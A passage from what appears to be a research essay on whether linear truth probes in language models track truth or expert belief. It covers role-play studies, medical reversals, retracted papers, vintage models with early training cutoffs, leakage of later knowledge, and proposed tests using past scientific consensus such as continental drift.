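| Cholera has never reached Europe | 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

In all of these cases, the truth (T) matches current expert belief (S-now) but not past expert belief (S-then). If a probe gives a low reading to "bad air causes cholera", it isn't tracking S-then, but it could be tracking either the model's own estimate of the truth or S-now. A high reading would be more surprising, because the model can recall the correction. It would suggest that the probe tracks an outdated source, or perhaps how often a claim appears in text.

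### Historical characters and the beliefs of their time

Sturgeon and colleagues used statements like these to test whether a model that plays a historical character comes to represent that character's beliefs as true. Their 15 characters included ten real people, such as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each character, another language model wrote 120 statements per category, half on the character's field and half on general knowledge of the period.

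The main comparison was between two kinds of statements that are false by present knowledge. Informed people of the period accepted the era-believed statements. The era-false statements cover the same topics, but the character would have rejected them. A consistent difference between their probe readings therefore has to come from something other than present truth.

The probes were of the standard type. The result that best separates truth from expert belief comes from the model before it was asked to play a character. On a scale where higher means "more true", true statements that the period accepted averaged +0.41, false statements that it believed averaged −1.10, and false statements that it rejected averaged −0.97. A probe for S-then would have placed the falsehoods that the period believed near the true statements, but they scored slightly below the falsehoods that the period rejected.

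This result also counts somewhat against the idea that the probe measures how likely a statement is to appear in text. People wrote a lot about the aether and about bad air as a cause of disease, while few had any reason to write down most of the era-false statements. The argument isn't conclusive, because modern writers often mention the aether only to deny that it exists.

Other evidence suggests that the distinction models draw between what is true and what sounds true is unstable during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then judges common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between following truth and following what sounds true. A good result on one finished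 model may therefore not carry over to another.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to distinguish era-believed from era-false statements, and it was right 95.2% of the time. The cosine of the angle between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. Two random directions would typically give a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.023, so there is no sign of a relationship.

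This is good evidence that the truth probe is not actually tracking what people of the period would have endorsed. It provides no evidence about S-now, because both sets of statements are false and today's experts reject both. The 95.2% may also partly reflect differences in subject matter, since the era-believed sets contain superseded theories and the era-false sets include invented historical events.

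### What role-play changed

The researchers induced each character in four ways:

- A prompt described the character's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge.
- A prompt contained up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the character.
- Light fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Character training, a deeper method, started from a short description of the character's worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers that fit the description, and then to describe itself as the character.

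When asked for its name, birthplace and so on, Llama 3.3 70B played the character 100% of the time with the descriptive prompt and 98.4% of the time after light fine-tuning. With 32 biographical facts, it did so about half the time.

The probe's readings changed much less. On a scale where 0 is the average for simple false statements and 1 is the average for simple true ones, light fine-tuning raised the reading for false statements that the period believed by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. True statements that the period accepted read 0.86 after the fine-tuning. The false statements started well above 0, probably because superseded theories sound more plausible than simple falsehoods.

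| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Movement toward "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is a comparison from the same study. Training a model on harmful medical advice can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. That row gives the probe movement for false statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. It shows that the scale can register a larger shift than role-play produced.

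The +0.124 for character training is harder to interpret. Sturgeon and colleagues describe it in one place as the movement of era-believed statements, and in another as how much more those statements moved than era-false ones. They measured it at layer 30, but they also found that a probe trained on plain text ranks chat-formatted statements no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 of this model. Such a probe works at layer 56, where the relative movement was +0.201 with a probe retrained on the new model and +0.04 with the original probe. Character training probably shifted what the model represents as true, but the size of the shift depends heavily on how one measures it.

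Role-play also had a smaller, selective effect. It lowered the probe's readings for every kind of statement, including plain truths, but less for era-believed statements than for era-false ones. To find the source of this difference, the researchers replaced the biographical facts with other material. On Llama, the difference in the probe's raw units was 0.88 with the right character's biography, 0.67 with facts from other characters' lives and about 0.33 with neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica. Facts about other historical figures therefore produced about three-quarters of the effect. On Qwen 3 8B, only the right biography produced a positive difference. The Llama readings also come from layer 30, so they need the same caution. If they are right, the probe's readings slightly reflect the period's outlook, among other things.

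### Whether the models stood by the old beliefs

The last two columns of the table come from behavioral tests. In the first, the researchers put a claim that was believed in its era into the model's earlier reply, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. For instance, a model that represents the aether as real should use it when reasoning about light.

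When challenged, models with light fine-tuning usually retracted era-believed claims. They defended these claims 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that were true and accepted in the period and 0.5% for era-false claims. They often stayed in character while retracting. The probe's reading weakly predicted which claims a model would defend. The defense rate rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average reading to 27% for those one standard deviation above it.

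These tests support the conclusion that the role-play was mostly shallow, but they do not separate truth from present expert belief (S-now). Today's experts reject the claims believed in the era, and the challenge even invokes expert opinion, so a model has the same reason to retract those claims whether it relies on its own estimate of the truth or on S-now.

### Medical reversals

Medicine has many overturned claims because randomized trials regularly fail to support practices that doctors had considered standard. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) includes 395 of these reversals in a collection of 45,134 clinical claims. The paper tests whether the activations of 22 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, reveal how strong the evidence for a claim is, separately from whether the claim is true. It includes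 the reversals because they are false claims that once seemed to have strong support, which is a rare combination.

This looks close to what a test of expert belief needs, since good experts trust a claim more when the evidence for it is stronger. But among the claims with the highest evidence grade, the source of a claim is almost enough to tell whether it is true. Of the 117 true claims, 105 come from the findings of one US panel on community health and 12 from those of another on preventive care. Of the 396 false claims, 395 come from a published list of reversals.

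The texts also differ greatly in length and style. The median reversal is 130 words long, while the median claim from the two panels is 9 to 15 words. A probe could therefore separate true from false almost perfectly by detecting length or style. Tayebi Arasteh recognized this and excluded the comparison from the study's conclusions about truth.

A more basic problem is that the label on a reversal may not apply to its text. One reversal concerns the belief that lockable storage boxes for pesticides prevent self-poisoning in rural Asia. The label "false" refers to this belief, but the models processed a summary of a large trial in Sri Lanka, which reports that the boxes did not reduce self-poisoning and ends by calling this a reversal. The summary is accurate, so a perfect truth probe would mark it as true and be scored as wrong. If most of the 395 texts follow this pattern, as their length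 suggests, many of the labels are backwards.

The study's methods section also describes a test of whether probes match the old or the new state of the evidence, depending on each model's training cutoff. This test would bear directly on S-then and S-now, but Tayebi Arasteh reports no result from it. All 395 reversals are labeled only with their pre-reversal status, so there is no later status to compare. The cutoffs could not have made much difference anyway, because the list of reversals dates from 2019 and the models from 2023 or later, so every model could have been trained on every correction.

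One part of the collection tests truth more cleanly. It pairs the results of individual trials, such as "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo", with versions that reverse the direction of the effect, so true and false claims have the same source and style. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median probe scored 58.5, and 18 of the 22 models were above chance. These scores come from only 34 test claims, and a model may not have learned the results of obscure trials.

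The study also found that the direction for evidence strength is perpendicular to the direction for truth. This is almost no evidence about a source variable, or about whether truth probes ignore how well experts can support a claim, because there is little sign that these models represent evidence strength at all. The signal for it seems to be mostly vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words scored 78.9, while the median for activations was 71.8. Probes trained on two grading systems and tested on a third scored 52.0, close to chance. When asked directly to choose one of four grades, the models that gave usable answers were right about 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

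A better test would state each overturned practice in one short sentence, such as "lockable storage boxes reduce pesticide self-poisoning", and pair it with a sentence of the same length and pattern about a practice that later trials confirmed. This would remove most stylistic clues, and a researcher could then test a probe against S-then.

### Retracted papers and outdated advice

Models sometimes repeat claims that scientists have withdrawn or replaced. A model may do this because it never learned of the correction or cannot connect it to the claim, or because the older claim appears more often in the training text. It could also be relying on a source variable, but only one that estimates what earlier experts believed, because an accurate estimate of current expert belief would give the corrected answer.

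Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 studies that had been retracted or otherwise called into question. They made the request 30 times per study, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. But the researchers had not asked about retractions, so the model may have had information about some that it left out. Thelwall told Retraction Watch, in *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, that ChatGPT had also reported some retracted findings as true.

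In a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed articles and asked directly whether each had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs, but the models described 82 to 88% of them as not retracted.

The models had still learned something about the retractions, since they identified 12 to 18% of the retracted articles while wrongly calling only about 0.1% of ordinary articles retracted. All three correctly identified the same 14 articles, whereas independent answers would have produced less than one such agreement on average. The low scores may also understate what the models had learned, because the prompt told them to answer from the title and abstract. Many wrong answers said only that the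 text gave no sign of a retraction. Thelwall leaves open whether the models had forgotten the retractions or had stored them in a way that a title and abstract do not retrieve.

Retracted papers also make poor test cases because a retraction does not establish that a finding is false. One article in the set reported superconductivity near room temperature. Its retraction notice cites doubts about the origin of the materials, the processing of the data and the reliability of the measurements. An experimenter who labels every retracted claim false is therefore guessing at T for some of them.

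Ignorance is an even more likely explanation when the retraction came late. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote questions about claims from 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024. OLMo-3-7B gave the retracted paper's answer to 85 to 88% of them. These scores are high partly because the researchers had used the same model's answers to decide which questions to keep. The model had probably read little or nothing about the retractions, so even the best-informed writer in its training text would have accepted the claims.

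Paul and colleagues then trained the model to forget the claims. With one standard method, its score fell from 88% to 45% on the questions used in that training, but only from 85% to 78% on differently worded questions about the same claims. A model can evidently stop repeating a claim in response to one wording and still repeat it in response to another, so tests of overturned beliefs should use several wordings.

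Medical reviews offer better evidence about truth than retractions do, because a later review usually draws on more trials. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 questions on which a newer review had changed the verdict of an older one. Eight models had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and 32 to 41% of their answers matched the outdated verdict. A model guessing at random among the three answers would match it 33% of the time, so the results are mostly consistent with the models not knowing either verdict. For 237 of the questions, the older verdict was "not enough information", so there was no mistaken consensus to overturn.

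Vladika and colleagues suggest that models may give outdated answers because older verdicts appear more often in their training text. In Dolma, a large open collection of such text, the titles of older reviews do appear more often than those of newer ones, since people have had longer to cite and discuss them. The hypothesis is reasonable, but showing that frequency caused the errors would require comparing how often each verdict appears for each question.

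When the prompt includes the correction, a model's failure to apply it can't be explained by ignorance of it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to clinical recommendations, giving them both the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline (*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, 2026). The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases but fully applied it in only 77.9%.

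Little of that gap seems to come from persistent old beliefs. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, which the researchers examined most closely, 41.5% of answers did not fully apply the revision, but only 5.9% kept outdated content. More common errors included omitting a condition and misstating the strength of a recommendation. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content to 4.3%. The model may also have copied some of that content from the prompt, which contained the old recommendation.

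Ignorance therefore explains most of these mistakes at least as well as the alternatives. Frequency probably contributes, but none of these results measures its effect. The results also provide no direct evidence for a source variable, because the researchers examined the models' answers and not their activations.

A probe experiment could separate frequency from expert belief by using claims on which the two differ. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimates that 61% of the relevant documents in Dolma support a link between fluoride and cancer, and 31% support one between vaccines and autism. A probe that followed the majority of documents would give a high reading to the fluoride claim and a low one to the vaccine claim. A probe for either S-now or truth should give low readings to both.

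## Overturned consensus in models trained only on earlier text

A modern model's training text contains both the old belief and its correction, so tests on the model cannot separate truth from what today's experts say. One remedy is to use a vintage language model, which developers train from scratch only on text written before a chosen date, so that the correction is left out. If that date is the end of 1930, the training text contains no expert opinion from after 1930, and experimenters can use later findings to identify questions that experts of the time got wrong. The text may still include some of the evidence that eventually changed experts' minds, which would give the model a basis for a different answer from theirs.

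As with forecasts, the test cannot separate truth from what later writers, such as those of 1970, would say.

### Telling a modern model to forget

A cheaper alternative to training a model from scratch is to instruct a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended in a certain year. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works with Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. They mainly used questions that the models answered correctly without the instruction, so a failure meant that the model had used knowledge it was supposed to ignore.

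With a plain instruction, the models succeeded on 65 to 81% of questions that asked directly about a later change in the world. When the later event was only a cause of something in the question, they chose the right answer for the stated date 39 to 62% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered success on these causal questions. GPT-4o's rate fell from 51% to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up facts the model was meant to leave out. The best prompts made the model first restate its cutoff, recall relevant facts with their dates, or both, and raised success on the causal questions to between 59 and 71%.

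Asai and colleagues also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. The right answer was always no, which Llama gave 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 90% with the best prompt.

Questions about overturned science resemble the causal questions, on which the prompts worked least well. What people write about earthquakes, volcanoes and fossils now reflects the discovery that continents move, so a model cannot ignore that discovery by suppressing one fact. These success rates also measure only the model's answers, and a probe might still find the modern view in its activations.

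### Models with early cutoffs

The largest vintage model with published weights is probably talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). It was trained on English text from before 1931, because American works from before that year are out of copyright. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, with the same architecture and the same amount of compute. The training text for TypewriterLM (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*) ends just before the First World War. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built GPT-1900 to see whether a model could reach modern physics from nineteenth-century text.

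Other projects offer several cutoffs. Economic historians trained the Ranke-4B models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918, describes both Ranke-4B and the earlier TiMaGPT series. For recent years, *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) covers models trained on web pages in date order, and in *SciTBERT* (2026), Gebhart and Funk trained a separate small model on science and patents for each year from 2013.

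| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, almost all from books in Harvard's library |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | Several, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
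| TiMaGPT | Yearly, 2011 to 2022 | About the size of the smallest GPT-2 | Wikipedia revisions and news |
| Point-in-time models | 2013 to June 2025 | 1.5 and 4 billion | 170 billion and 1 trillion tokens of web text |
| SciTBERT | Yearly, 2013 to 2025 | 149 million | Papers, patents and educational web pages |

Models with recent cutoffs can be tested on claims that experts have abandoned in the past decade. Models with earlier cutoffs are better for this question because historians have had time to establish who believed what and which evidence was already in print.

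A useful vintage model must also represent what people of its period would say, or S cannot compete with M. There is fairly good evidence that talkie does. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 866 questions written from texts published between 1831 and 1930, and scores open models by whether they give the authentic answer a higher probability than the alternatives. On missing phrases and sentences, the basic version of talkie was right 39.5% of the time and its modern twin 18.2%. On questions of knowledge and inference, the scores were 44.0% and 34.1%. Vintage models did worse than commercial ones at writing free-form answers, but a probe doesn't require written answers.

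### Surprise at later events

Levine and colleagues checked talkie's cutoff with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. For each one, they calculated how surprising the text was to the model:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / (length of the description in bytes).

P is the probability the model assigns to the whole description. Dividing by length makes long and short descriptions comparable. Average surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

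Luo and colleagues applied a similar measure to 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. Surprise rose around the cutoff for TypewriterLM and other vintage models. For the modern Llama-3.1-8B, it stayed roughly flat and fell slightly for recent events. In the vintage models, the rise began slightly before the cutoff, as one would expect if their training data has little coverage of the last few years before it.

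These results show that the cutoffs have an effect. They are weak evidence on whether the models can anticipate anything, because a description of a moon landing is surprising partly due to its vocabulary. Comparing each description with a false one that uses the same words would come closer to measuring belief.

Luo and colleagues also tested recall by asking the models to explain each event and give its year, using 1,744 questions that a modern model could answer. The strict score required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, and the relaxed score required only such information.

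| Model | Events before cutoff, strict | Events before cutoff, relaxed | Events after cutoff, strict | Events after cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best conversational version | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, conversational version | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The columns for later events measure temporal leakage, which is text or facts in the training data from after the intended cutoff. The low scores in these columns don't rule out leakage, because a model that recalls few events of any date will also recall few leaked ones. If talkie recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones, its relaxed score would imply that about 1.7% (0.9 / 53.3) of the later events had leaked. The real share could easily be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in only a handful of documents.

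### How later knowledge gets in

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed several of his New Deal laws. It also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had tried to prevent this by using a classifier to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases. They attribute such leaks to modern texts catalogued with the wrong date and to old texts with introductions or footnotes added by later editors.

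TypewriterLM could answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to the library catalogue, which dates a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of any journal founded before 1913 had passed the filter.

Later information can also leak in when old books are scanned. Conventional programs for converting page images to text make so many errors that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from their output as from human transcriptions. Modern AI-based transcription is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts. Gebhart and Funk point out a subtler route, the tokenizer that splits words into pieces. A tokenizer built from later text gives compact tokens to terms that became common only later. To avoid this, Gebhart and Funk built a new tokenizer for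 each year, and Luo and colleagues built one for 1913.

Later knowledge can also enter during post-training. Levine and colleagues began with question-and-answer pairs from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically, and an earlier version answered in the style of modern list articles after this process. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting every answer in their training set to words from a passage written before 1913 and a short list of function words. Claude Opus still wrote the first thousand questions for those answers.

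A probe study can avoid most of this by using the base model, which has had no post-training. Talkie's base model also scored much higher than its conversational version on *Chronologic*'s knowledge questions (44.0% against 25.1%) when Underwood and colleagues measured answer probabilities.

As with forecasts, leakage biases the test toward finding a truth variable. Overturned beliefs may be especially prone to leakage, since the introduction to a reissued scientific classic is a natural place to mention what its author got wrong.

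### Trying to reach modern physics from text before 1900

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it reaches general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) suggest a more formal version in which a committee of experts picks a past breakthrough and the system receives everything known before it.

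Hla tried this with GPT-1900. He gave the model observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, a starting point for general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a *Nature* feature, says the model once described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But the model failed most of the time, and usually imitated the phrasing of old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

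One published version of the model is *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. Hla trained the base model further on physics texts, then on physics questions with answers. Finally, he used reinforcement learning to train it to explain why the old physics fails on the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay. This version scores 0.58 on his physics evaluation. According to its documentation, it is an earlier milestone, a later version is the best, and the model should only be expected to do well on physics prompts.

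The score is weak evidence that the model worked anything out from what was known in 1900. Hla kept the version of the model that scored highest on the evaluation during training, which inflates the score. The rewards probably also reflect modern knowledge, since someone had to decide which explanations to reward. Luo and colleagues add that GPT-1900's conversational training used answers written freely by modern models.

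Failures are also hard to interpret. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had very little data to generalise from when he developed general relativity, so he had to invent new premises, which Zahavy thinks language models have no mechanism for doing. Whether or not he is right, a model could fail to invent relativity and still be good at weighing published evidence. A test of truth against expert belief requires only the second ability, so it should use claims that were already in print but that experts rejected.

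### A test with the beliefs of 1930

The most informative experiment would fit a standard truth probe to the basic version of talkie, using facts that nobody contested in 1930, such as where cities are and what water is made of. The researcher would then apply the probe to pairs of statements, each containing a false statement that informed people of the period believed and a true one that they rejected. The researcher would group the pairs by how much evidence against the accepted view was already in print.

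- **None.** Astronomers thought that Mercury rotates once in 88 days, always keeping one face to the Sun. Radar showed in 1965 that it rotates once in 59 days.
- **Some.** Physicists thought that the atomic nucleus contains electrons. By 1929, measurements on nitrogen had given results that did not fit, and the discovery of the neutron in 1932 resolved the problem.
- **A lot.** Most geologists thought that the continents had always been where they are. Alfred Wegener had argued since 1912 that they move, with evidence from several fields.

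The first group tests for leakage of later text into the training data. No reader in 1930 had grounds to doubt that Mercury rotates once every 88 days, so M equals S. If a probe scores 59 days as more likely to be true, it has picked up either leaked text or a clue in the wording.

Experts also tend to be less confident where there is more evidence against them, so S may itself move toward the truth from one group to the next. A researcher therefore has to account for expert opinion separately. For each pair, let *d* be the probe's reading for the true statement minus its reading for the false one, *s* the same difference in expert acceptance, and *e* the strength of the contrary evidence, with 0 for none. The formula to fit is

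d = a + b·s + c·e.

If the probe reads a source variable, *c* should be close to zero, because the evidence affects the reading only through what experts concluded from it. If it reads a truth variable, *c* should be positive. Leakage spread evenly across subjects would make *a* positive, because the probe would favor the truth even where there was no evidence for it.

Anyone who rates *e* knowing that Wegener was right will tend to find his evidence impressive, so the pairs should include minority claims that looked respectable in 1930 and later failed. In 1927, the psychologist William McDougall reported experiments in which rats seemed to inherit the effects of their parents' training. A probe that responds to controversy would move toward McDougall's claim as well as Wegener's, while a truth variable should favor Wegener's more if his evidence really was better.

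### Continental drift with a 1930 cutoff

By 1930, much of the case for continental drift was available in English. A translation of Wegener's book came out in 1924. The evidence included the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America, fossils of the same extinct plants and reptiles on both sides of the Atlantic, and traces of ancient ice sheets in places that are now hot. In 1927, the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a detailed comparison of the rocks on the two continents.

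Most geologists remained unconvinced. They explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, and the physicist Harold Jeffreys argued that no known force could push continents through the Earth's crust. Opinion changed in the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor.

The test statements need careful wording. "Africa and South America were once connected" is a poor test, because believers in land bridges also accepted it. A better pair is "Africa and South America once lay side by side" and "Africa and South America have always lain far apart".

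A truth variable might not mark the first statement as true, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the continents moved. The fossils, the rocks and the traces of ice are each three times as likely if they did, and treating them as independent multiplies the odds by 27, to 3 to 1. But suppose the lack of any known force is ten times as likely if the continents stayed put. The odds then fall to 0.3 to 1, or a probability of 23%. Experts who judged the lack of a known force to be 30 times as likely, instead of ten, would end at 9%.

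M would then be 0.23 and S 0.09. Both are below one half, so even a perfect probe for M would give drift a low reading. A researcher who scored the probe only as right or wrong would wrongly conclude that it tracks expert opinion. A more useful test is whether the reading is higher than expert opinion alone would predict.

| What the probe reads | Mercury's 59-day rotation | Side-by-side continents | McDougall's inherited training |
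|---|---|---|---|
| Expert belief in 1930 | Low | Low, in line with expert acceptance | Low, in line with expert acceptance |
| The model's own estimate | Low | Higher than expert acceptance predicts, perhaps still below one half | Little or no higher than expert acceptance predicts |
| Later knowledge that leaked in | High if the leak covers it | High | Low |
| Controversy | Low | Raised | Raised |

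Drift is far more famous than Mercury's rotation, so leaked text could easily include the later view of drift but not of Mercury. The second and third rows would then look alike. A researcher can check for this by testing statements about the later discoveries that settled the question of drift, such as "magnetic stripes run parallel to the ridges on the ocean floor". Nothing published by 1930 supported that claim, so a high reading would point to leaked text about drift.

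It is also unclear who the best-informed writer on drift was in 1930. With hindsight, one could choose du Toit, but then S would agree with the truth and the case would be useless as a test. The choice has to rest on what a reader of the time could have known, which favors the leading textbooks and reference works. To estimate S for the model, a researcher could write the opening of such a textbook passage and compare the probabilities talkie assigns to the two endings.

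A second version of the test could compare Ranke-4B models with different cutoffs. Between 1913 and 1946, most geologists continued to reject continental drift while the published evidence for it grew. In 1931, just too late for talkie's training data, the British geologist Arthur Holmes published his main paper on a possible mechanism, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust. The probe's reading for drift should stay about equally low at every cutoff if it tracks a source variable, and rise with later cutoffs if it tracks a truth variable. Each model would need its own probe, because separately trained models do not share a set of directions.

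Even with all this, drift counts as roughly one case, so the experiment needs dozens of reversals from different fields.

### Whether present vintage models are good enough

If the probe tracked expert belief rather than truth, the result would be hard to interpret today, because talkie may be too weak to evaluate the evidence independently. Luo and colleagues found that it correctly answered 55.8% of the easier questions in a school science test, where guessing gets about 25%. A modern model with a third as many parameters got 77.4%. A model at talkie's level seems unlikely to weigh fossils against geophysics better than the geologists of 1930 did. TypewriterLM is weaker and was trained on little science, with Royal Society papers making up 0.13% of its training text.

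Learning to predict many facts also doesn't guarantee that a model finds their common cause. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and the model learned a different wrong law for each system. A vintage model might likewise store the fossils, the rocks and the traces of ice as separate facts, without connecting them to moving continents.

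The probe could also fail because it doesn't carry over to new kinds of statement. In a comment on *how well do truth probes generalise*, one of the researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* reported that such probes carried over better in larger versions of Llama 2. Those versions ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and talkie, with 13 billion, is near the bottom of that range.

Two checks would make a negative result more informative. The first is to fit a probe in the same way to the modern twin, whose training text contains the correction. If that probe does not classify drift as true, the method fails on statements of this kind and the result for talkie is uninformative. The comparison is imperfect because the twin's text is also cleaner and covers different subjects. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs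 from a vintage one only in its cutoff. The second check is to give talkie the evidence for drift in a prompt without stating the conclusion. If the probability it assigns to drift does not rise, the model probably cannot use that evidence, and there is no reason to expect M to differ from S.

No published study appears to have fitted a truth probe to a model trained only on earlier text. The closest in design, by Sturgeon and colleagues, used modern models playing historical characters. Its test statements included truths that the character's period rejected. None of the methods used to make a model play a character lowered the probe's readings for these truths relative to truths that the period accepted. The comparison is weakened because the two sets covered different topics, and the models had been trained on text that gave the modern view of both.

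The closest work on a vintage model's internals is *Who does Talkie say it is?*, in which the historian Benjamin Breen turns individual neurons in talkie up or down and records how it answers when asked who it is. The answers range from an Egyptian sin-cleanser to a water-hen. This doesn't bear directly on truth, but it shows that outsiders can already read and change the model's activations. The modern twin's weights are public too, so most of the work in a first probe study would be historical: finding the reversals, writing the pairs and rating the evidence then in print.

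## Conclusions a model can derive where no author has stated an answer

A model can reach a correct conclusion that appears nowhere in its training text, but whether this separates truth from expert belief depends on how an expert would handle the same question. If the expert could easily work out the answer, S equals the truth. If the question is too hard for them to work out, S should be near 0.5. If they expect the wrong answer, as mathematicians have with some conjectures, S opposes the truth. Cases where experts don't expect the wrong answer come first, because they are far more common and easier to build.

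### Fresh arithmetic and computable dates

Probably nobody has written "48,271,903 + 17,604,288 = 65,876,191". There are about 8 quadrillion ways to pick two eight-digit numbers, so a training set of 20 trillion tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of such sums. A model that reliably tells true ones from false ones must be doing something like addition. But any careful writer would agree with this sum after a few seconds' work, and a model that predicts what that writer would say has to do the same addition. T, S and M are all close to 1.

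Sums that no author has answered therefore separate truth from what people have stated. They can rule out that a probe only detects how often the training text asserts a claim, but they are not evidence against a source variable.

The same is largely true of harder arithmetic. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave models 1,000 four-digit multiplication problems and had them answer immediately, without written steps. Given ten solved examples, Qwen3.5-397B got about 91% right. Few people could do that in their heads, so a writer who had to answer instantly would be close to guessing. But people who publish the answer to such a problem have normally worked it out on paper, so a model learns to predict writers who get it right.

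False versions of these statements should be hard to reject without working out the answer. The product 4,817 × 6,253 must end in 1, because 7 × 3 = 21, so a model can reject a product ending in 4 from the last digits alone. Changing the correct answer, 30,120,701, to 30,102,701 keeps the last digit, the approximate size and the sum of the digits. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions are less reliable for arithmetic, so a probe could fail on such pairs for that reason alone.

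Some facts about the future can also be calculated. Almanacs give the dates of eclipses centuries ahead, and anyone who knows the calendar rules can work out that 1 March 2731 will be a Sunday. The evidence for these facts was available before the training cutoff, so a model and an astronomer should agree on them. They are good controls for tests on events after the cutoff, because a probe that gives a low reading to every statement with a future date will also give low readings to true statements about eclipses.

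### Inferring what no document says

A conclusion is harder for any single writer to reach when the evidence for it is spread across many documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could draw such conclusions. They invented names such as "City 50337" for five real cities and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or compass direction from the disguised city to a known one at least 2,000 kilometers away. No statement identified the disguised city or named its country.

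When asked what City 50337 was, the trained models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighboring countries. The models wrote out no reasoning, and their prompts contained none of the distances. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in an untrained model's prompt, it essentially failed. The trained models therefore probably worked out the location during training rather than reconstructing it from memorized distances when asked.

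Other tasks gave similar but less reliable results. Models trained on single coin flips gave a higher probability to a bias of 0.8 when their coin had that bias than when its bias was 0.7. This difference correctly classified 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, though telling the two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could often write down simple functions, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and noted that they had built special datasets to elicit it.

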